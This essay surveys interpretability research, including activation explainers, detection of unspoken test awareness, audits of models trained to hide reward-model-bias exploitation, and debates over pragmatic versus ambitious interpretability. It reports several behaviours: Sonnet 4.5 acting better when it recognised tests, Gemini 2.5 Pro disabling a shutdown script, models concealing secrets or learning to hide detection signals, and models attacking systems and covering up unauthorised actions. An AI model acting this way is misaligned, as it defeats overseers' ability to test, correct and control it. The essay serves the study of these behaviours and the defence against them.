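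Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a change in what the model believes about its reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering might instead act like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the altered state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The difference may not matter much for predicting what the model will do, but it matters more if someone quotes the description as evidence of what the model thought.

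A random direction is also a rather easy control to beat. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that every favourable result needs a control that resembles the real intervention in all relevant respects but carries no information about the variable under test. In the experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had picked a certain wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

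Eftekharizadeh tested whether the model still uses the expert's choice when it explains its answer. In the model with the largest effect, one direction in the activations predicted that choice (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it changed the explanation step more than intervening on a random direction did. As a control, Eftekharizadeh fitted another direction the same way after shuffling the expert's choices among the questions. Intervening on this direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

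For the rhyme, a control of this kind would change as many words in the description but leave the rhyme alone. By Eftekharizadeh's standard, failing the control means only that a causal link is "not established", since the model might use the information in a way the test doesn't cover.

### Measuring unspoken test awareness

Developers want to know whether a model recognizes safety tests, because it might behave better in a test than with real users. Sometimes this recognition appears in the model's reasoning, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognized a test without mentioning it. They used their autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grader found awareness in any description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

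The method flagged awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never voiced awareness. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The percentages depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model had no such awareness. The rule can also miss real awareness. On a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the model voiced awareness more often than the autoencoder detected it, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes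 it is in one.

They also varied how much the situation seemed like a test. Steering Opus towards a representation of testing raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to sound more like real users lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations.

Šekrst and Geld object that these results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. A state that represents artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. The objection is strong against the comparison of tests with real use and against the rewritten prompts, since both change the wording. It is weaker against the steering, because the steering directions came from comparing a prompt that says the model is undergoing testing with one that doesn't. But even those directions might represent testing as a topic rather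 than a belief about the current conversation.

### Models with trained secrets

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a secret into a model and checking whether a tool reveals it. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits biases in reward models. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 such biases, then taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew these were documented biases.

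The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an autoencoder, an SAE or a search through training data. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause even without access to the training data, which agents could not reliably do with earlier tools. They typically got the model to show a biased behavior, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions of that behavior as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data.

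SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They revealed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of a reward-model bias, possibly because the SAE had trained only on generic text that didn't include the documents about the invented study. The autoencoder, whose training text was restricted in the same way, had other limits. It didn't help when agents could search only the pretraining data, because they found the invented study so quickly. It also didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found, and explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

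The comparison favours the autoencoder in one respect, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the secretive model and so already had the secret in its weights. Its mention of the Oxford study may have come from those weights instead of the activation. An auditor can use the information either way, but the mention is weaker evidence that the activation contained it.

Tests with secret words don't have this problem when the explainer comes from the original model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the four released autoencoders to 12 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had not been trained on the fine-tuned models, yet they produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

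Success with trained secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a given prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent read the conversation and could also consult an activation oracle, an autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies, even after another model had spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

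The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely said that one caused the other. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. One description can name a secret word, because it is a single concept, but "the parameter names caused this mistake" is a relation between two things. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent intervene on the model, so the result doesn't apply to activation patching or steering.

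Reconstructing activations more accurately may not fix this. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately. It also found that much of an intervention's influence passed through the question and through filler tokens rather than the meaningful words of the response, so someone who reads only the descriptions of those words could miss that influence.

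### Whether explainers convey more than the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explainers do more than recover the text. It takes a model that answers the explainers' questions, such as what a country's currency is, from the text alone. It compares this model with an explainer trained on LatentQA's questions and with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt without any special training.

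| Model | Trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Reading the text worked at least as well as reading the activations. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most tasks, answering from this reconstruction worked about as well as using the explainer trained on LatentQA. When the explainer knew facts that the target didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge, so a user could wrongly conclude that the target knew them too.

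These results show that several popular tests can't establish whether an explainer reveals anything beyond the text, though some explainers still might. Bazzani and Mossing designed tests for this purpose around facts that help predict a text but that assistants seldom comment on: a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B about each in 32 ways. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than with the text. The descriptions therefore contained information from Qwen's activations that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions' advantage could shrink with more capable models.

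Activation oracles are especially hard to evaluate in this respect because much of their training consists of predicting nearby text. They have usually done worse on tasks whose answers can't be inferred from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also made things up confidently, and the errors were hard to spot.

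*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models to make such errors visible. The first reconstructs the text from an activation, and the second answers questions using only this reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a person can see whether the information was missing from the reconstruction or the second model misread it. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an activation oracle scored 38% on questions about the gist and 47% on details. The paper's best system scored 62% on both, up to 17.1 points above the strongest earlier method on gist and up to 9.3 points on details. But the system is designed to recover the text, so it doesn't show what the model added to it.

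### Combining checks that share errors

None of these checks is decisive, so it makes sense to use more than one. In an invented example, an explainer makes 200 claims about a model, half of them true. One tool supports 80 of the 100 true claims and 30 of the 100 false ones, so a claim it supports has a 73% chance (80/110) of being true.

A second tool supports 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it supports 48 of the 80 true claims and 6 of the 30 false ones. The probability that a claim is true rises to 48/54, or 89%, when both tools support it.

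Now suppose the two tools tend to make the same mistakes. The second tool still supports 20 of the 100 false claims, but 15 of these are among the 30 that misled the first tool:

| Support for the claim | True claims left | False claims left | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| First tool | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Both, with independent errors | 48 | 6 | 89% |
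| Both, with many shared errors | 48 | 15 | 76% |
| Both, with all the second tool's errors shared | 48 | 20 | 71% |

In the last row, the second tool's support makes the claim slightly less likely to be true than it was with the first tool's support alone. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases using only each tool's separate error rate. They would have to test both tools on the same set of claims whose answers are known, and count how often both are wrong on the same claim.

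Interpretability tools may share errors for several reasons. An autoencoder and an SAE may read the same layer and learn from the same kind of text. Language models often write the SAE's labels, the autoencoder's first summaries and the grades, so a misconception common among language models could affect all three. If an explainer was trained on Neuronpedia's labels, comparing its output with those labels won't reveal the errors it learned from them.

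The clearest example is a reconstructor that has trained alongside its verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* used artificial texts in which the researcher knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the pair developed a private code, in which the verbalizer wrote false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. The original reconstructor relied on 53% to 89% of the statements about the affected facts. An independent reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer relied on only 8% to 23% of them, but it still relied on the true statements.

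The same concern applies, more mildly, to steering with edited descriptions. The reconstructor that turns the edit into a direction was trained with the verbalizer, so both could assign the same wrong meaning to a phrase. The model's response is independent of both, so if the edit has the intended effect and a similar but irrelevant edit doesn't, that is much better evidence than the reconstruction score.

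### Training against a checker

If a checker, even a good one, supplies the training reward, training favours any claim that passes, whether true or false. Suppose the first tool in the example, which wrongly passes 30 of the original 100 false claims, is used as the reward. The explainer learns to make more false claims of the kind that pass. Once 80% of its false claims pass, the same share as of its true ones, passing is no longer evidence that a claim is true, even though the tool hasn't changed.

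*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes such a case. The researcher rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The score rose, but a separate audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had only merged and rearranged its sentences, changing which ones the score counted.

Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a language model that compared claims with the text and rewarded the true ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are seldom false. When they added it only for the last 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training, the descriptions contained considerably fewer false claims. Most other abilities stayed about the same, although the autoencoder got worse at naming injected concepts.

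The reward covers only claims that the text can confirm or refute, so a verbalizer might learn to make careful claims about the text while its claims about the model remain just as unreliable. In Bazzani and Mossing's test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, performance hardly changed after the first 100 steps of training, whatever improvements they made. They suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

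Scores can also mislead when the same model gives the rewards and the final grades. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for both. As their scores rose over several rounds of training, the reconstructed texts became repetitive. In one of their best systems, the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose from under 2% to 37%. In some further tests graded by a different model, their method invented patient names far less often than the alternatives did, so the improvement isn't only an artefact of the grader. Researchers can get this kind of evidence only if they keep at least one checker out of training.

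## The dispute over which interpretability research to pursue

Researchers who agree on most of the evidence so far still disagree about what to work on next. Some want to give up complete reverse-engineering and use whatever methods work to solve present-day safety problems. Others want to keep pursuing complete reverse-engineering, or to train AI systems to explain neural networks. The disagreement became public in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had changed its research direction.

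### DeepMind's proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now picks problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well and measures its progress on them by experiment. AGI has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

The models that worry the team most don't exist yet, so it works on stand-ins, which it calls proxy tasks. Its lead example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The reason was that Sonnet had become much better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action whenever it did. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, explains, Anthropic's researchers compared the activations for two prompts. One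 said something like "you're in a test" and the other something like "you are talking to a real user". They then steered the model away from the difference:

direction = activation for the test prompt − activation for the real-user prompt

new activation = old activation − α × direction

Here α sets the strength. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time.

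DeepMind's team gets from its overall aim to this experiment in three steps:

1. Developers need to measure how well aligned future models are.
2. They can do so only if models don't act differently when someone tests them. The team calls an intermediate goal like this a North Star.
3. Researchers therefore take a current model that does act differently in tests, and see whether they can stop it.

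A proxy task is worth using only if success on it would make researchers more confident about the North Star. The team also warns against optimizing a proxy too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a proxy task and still miss strategic deception.

The team acknowledges that the Sonnet result may also be flawed, because the direction may contain more than awareness of testing. For example, if the test prompt also makes the model more careful, subtracting the direction makes it less careful, and the steering itself causes part of the 8%. The team doesn't think this happened, but anyone who uses the method on a new model would have to check.

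The method impressed the team because it required so little. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet, and a direction from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as the SAEs the field had spent years on. The team now tries the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt included an instruction to put shutdown first, the model always complied.

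Another of the team's reasons is that it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it takes seriously the chance that AGI will arrive in two to five. It calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argues only that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, not that ambitious work should stop. More contentiously, it proposes that people should judge ambitious work too by its results on tasks, instead of by measures such as reconstruction error.

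### Whether proxy tasks reward understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, argues that interpretability research can be judged by how much it teaches researchers about how a model works, or by whether it improves a metric someone cares about, such as how often a monitor catches deception. The post predicts that the second standard will take over because improvement in a metric is much easier to show. Methods that look inside the model would then be at a disadvantage, because they require more resources and must compete with methods that never look inside, such as rewriting a prompt. The post expects the surviving projects to be those that beat the baseline, whether or not they helped explain the model.

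The Sonnet example fits this description, and DeepMind's team says that its main result was an application rather than an insight. But the team also argues that proxy tasks can measure understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. The team admits that some solutions were shortcuts that amounted to "a fancy semantic search", because the investigators had the training data and a small part of it was obviously suspicious.

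The team's better defence is that a prediction can serve as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. A researcher could hardly get a series of such predictions right without learning something about the mechanism.

The blog post says natural language autoencoders could fail on both measures, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the statement may be false. It is right about the first measure. On the second, the method has at least some practical value, because AI agents that used an autoencoder found the root cause of a model's trained misbehaviour.

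### Curiosity against planning

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised another objection in a comment on the DeepMind team's post. Ngo thinks that asking how a project will have impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years.

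Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Shah thinks that several current lines of work, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could confirm this in advance.

The disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. Ngo doesn't think disaster is certain without a deep theory of intelligence. He thinks engineering-style work reduces risk only with some luck and may also do harm. Mechanistic interpretability is one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. Shah accepts that almost any project could backfire, but expects the total effect to be clearly positive.

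Neither side can settle this dispute with historical examples. People remember Darwin and forget the curious naturalists whose ideas led nowhere, while a long series of small improvements may depend on a theory that someone worked out decades earlier. The practical question is how much of the field's research should be curiosity-driven. Members of DeepMind's team agree that some of it should be, but disagree about how much. They explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

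Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet, relies less on proxy tasks. According to DeepMind's account, the team explores a strange behaviour until it understands it, and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. The Sonnet work, the best-known success of pragmatic interpretability, is therefore good evidence for studying current models, but not for choosing the proxy task first.

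### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind team's post, as his personal opinion rather than the position of OpenAI's interpretability team. One of his two main arguments is an analogy with debugging. A programmer looking for a fault can add lines that print a few values, run the program again and guess from the results, but each run gives little information and can mislead. With a debugger, the programmer can pause the program and inspect any value, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding of a network to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a scheming model acts just like one that isn't scheming.

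This is a strong argument for better tools but a weaker one for complete reverse-engineering. Programmers use debuggers on programs they have mostly never read. They need to be able to inspect any part, which is close to the extendable account Olah wanted, and they can do so because people gave the variables meaningful names. A debugger for a neural network would need meaningful units wherever the researcher looks.

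Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Gao likens using a method without that understanding to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Many pragmatic methods "will definitely break at some point", Gao adds, and their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

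DeepMind's team replies that it is hard to know what will carry over, and that much of the field's existing work doesn't. The evidence on small networks supports this, since even the explanation of modular addition didn't fit networks with a slightly different design. Mostly methods carried over, such as looking for circles in the activations and testing the result by ablation. Pragmatic research can also produce methods that last. For example, subtracting one prompt's activations from another's should be easy to try on any model with accessible activations.

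The commenter who told Gao that full human understanding is unattainable still likes most of the research that Gao recommends. The commenter wants it to be part of the field's work because it is especially likely to create new abilities and to remain useful for very different AI systems. The commenter mainly objects to setting a goal that is probably impossible, and suspects that the two of them don't disagree much about what people should do.

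### Training on what the tools detect

A different commenter on Gao's essay defends ambitious work by arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. Many of these methods find a signal of bad behaviour, such as the output of a deception probe, and then push the model to reduce that signal. The model may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. Using the signal to choose between finished models creates less of this pressure than training on it directly, but still creates some. In the commenter's view, researchers who understood the mechanism could fix the cause instead, and a measure based on that deeper understanding might also be harder to evade.

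The worry is reasonable, because when a researcher rewarded a verbalizer for passing one check, its score improved but it did not become more accurate. Goodfire has made the most direct attempt to overcome this problem. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) proposes using interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example.

Suppose the training text solves a maths problem in pirate speech. The model gets better at maths, but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire estimates how strongly the text would affect each SAE feature from the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how small changes in an activation would change the loss:

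effect on a feature = average over tokens of [feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)]

A person or another model could read the labels on the most affected features to see what the model would learn from this example, then keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. Goodfire says that other algorithms do work, because they don't oppose what the training data pushes the model to learn.

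Its main evidence concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, published the same month, Goodfire used a probe to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The probe read a copy of the model whose weights were frozen, so the model being trained could improve its score only by writing different text. If the probe had read the model being trained, that model could have changed its activations until the probe stopped responding. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

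This shows that training on a signal doesn't always make it unreliable. If the model had merely learned to write falsehoods that the probe misses, people would notice, because they can look up whether a factual statement is true. However, they couldn't check for a hidden goal this way.

Goodfire also suggests keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the final test. SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition need little enough compute to run during training, while activation oracles and AI agents could do a slower and more thorough check before release. Goodfire concedes that this protects the test only to the extent that the test tools differ from the training tools, and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information.

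### Training an assistant to learn the model's structure

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind predictive concept decoders, replied to both Nanda and Gao in December 2025. He thinks that pragmatic researchers are right to test their work on actual behaviour, but pay too little attention to how a network builds complicated computations out of simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take that structure seriously, but their route seems to him very indirect and possibly impossible. He proposes to train an AI assistant to do the work:

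1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about the target's internal structure. It might have to predict the results of interventions, or name the neurons to ablate in order to switch a behaviour off.
2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Make what it has learned available to people, for instance by forcing its answers through a short list of concepts.

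Steinhardt presumes that a large enough assistant, given enough data, would come to understand the target completely. People would get answers to particular questions, and could test many of them. Something more structured, such as logical formulas, could later replace the list of concepts. He would also reward the assistant for how much its explanations help another language model, standing in for a person, predict the target.

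A great advantage of the proposal is that more computing power should improve the result without more human analysis. The first step is its weak point, because tasks that require knowledge of the target's structure are hard to find. Li and colleagues' Qwen explainer, for example, predicted patching results almost as well without the patched activation as with it. The decoders' concepts also stopped improving as training continued, so scale alone has not been enough so far.

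The stand-in for the human reader could also cause problems. Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations helped weaker models predict a target's behaviour but misled stronger ones. An assistant that learned to satisfy a weak reader might therefore produce explanations that seem helpful but contain false claims. Basing its reward on researchers' tests of those claims on the target would be safer but slower.

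### Li's map of methods

Belinda Li's essay arranges the field's methods by how well they scale and how faithful they are. In words, Li's diagram looks roughly like this:

| Method | Scalability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reverse-engineering | Low, because it needs painstaking manual analysis | High |
| Agents and programs that run existing tools | Higher, but only as good as the tools | Keeps some of the rigour |
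| Explainers that study a model from outside | High | Lower |
| Explainers with privileged access | High | Better than an outside explainer's, by definition |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Very high | No guarantee |

Li would class predictive concept decoders as outside explainers because their design differs from the target model's. Li expects a model with privileged access to need fewer examples than an outside explainer. A model trained to answer one kind of question about itself might also learn to answer others, which would help where mechanism-level tools are too slow to supply labels.

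Li also gives practical reasons for preferring an introspective model to a separate explainer. Li compares the situation with that of language models before ChatGPT, which had impressive abilities that few people could use. Someone could ask an introspective model why it gave a diagnosis, then tell it in the same conversation to stop taking the patient's gender into account. With a separate explainer, the user might get two conflicting accounts, which Li thinks would undermine trust in the main model. An auditor might see the conflict as an advantage, because it shows that at least one account is wrong.

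The fourth row of the table is in dispute because experiments on privileged access have given conflicting results. Li also hopes that a model's explanations and behavior will influence each other, so that training it to say "I ignore users' suggestions" would make it ignore them. In comments on a draft, Sam Marks pointed out that such training might instead break the link between what the model says and what it does. Li agreed that some kinds of training may break the link. If nobody noticed, the model would reassure its users while behaving as before, which is worse than giving no explanation.

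### What the approaches need from one another

Li acknowledges that explainers still depend on mechanism-level tools for supervision and checks. If such a tool finds the wrong feature, the check may reject a true explanation or accept a false one. Anyone who relies on explainers therefore has a reason to want better tools, even if they never plan to use them directly.

Partial interpretability tools can improve without becoming complete. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages many Jacobians, which are grids of numbers that estimate how small changes in one activation affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns how much weight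 to give each cluster, mostly to discard the bad ones. It shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, but it isn't designed to explain everything in the activation.

Some researchers already work on both sides. Steinhardt, for example, also co-authored the study by Arora and colleagues that found small circuits of neurons, which is fairly traditional mechanism-level research. DeepMind's team says that ambitious work has produced useful tools, although the work itself disappointed the team.

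Mechanism-level research can also do well on both of the blog post's measures. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to study "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In their tests on models trained to forget facts about cybersecurity, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped show how. Anyone who looked only at the models' lower test scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. This practical result depended on understanding one mechanism but not the whole network.

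Such examples weaken the argument that explainers need complete reverse-engineering. Checking a claim that something happened in the model requires a tool that covers that mechanism. Only a claim that something, such as a hidden goal, is absent from the whole model would require a complete account of it.

### What laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team made the biggest change of the year. It had mainly pursued a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the written reasoning of new models reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers may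 therefore need tools that read activations to detect what the text no longer shows.

Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, because its models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, and the team has invested heavily in them. Its plans still include basic research on how models think and generalize. Anthropic's fellowship programme has also supported some mechanism-level work, including the improved lens and Shone and Dunlap's research on neurons.

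Goodfire combines the two aims differently. It says that it can make progress on shaping models "without requiring complete mechanistic understanding", but also that how well it can shape them depends on how well it can interpret them. It therefore has a commercial reason to pay for research on neurons and circuits. It judges its tools by whether they make training produce the intended result, which is effectively a proxy task.

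Goodfire also employs Cammarata, the researcher whose views have shifted most strikingly toward optimism. He now recommends studying a network's own neurons and circuits directly, instead of first training a second network to untangle them. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (The Information, November 2026) reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks show that a leading laboratory may be willing to pay for mechanism-level research a year after DeepMind's team turned away from its most ambitious form, though they are not evidence that Cammarata is right about neurons.

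The Alignment Research Center still pursues the more ambitious research through AlgZoo and its contest, though the prize money is small compared with what the large laboratories can spend. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now give priority to nearer-term problems, so research on explaining whole networks depends more than before on a nonprofit, a start-up and individual researchers such as Gao.
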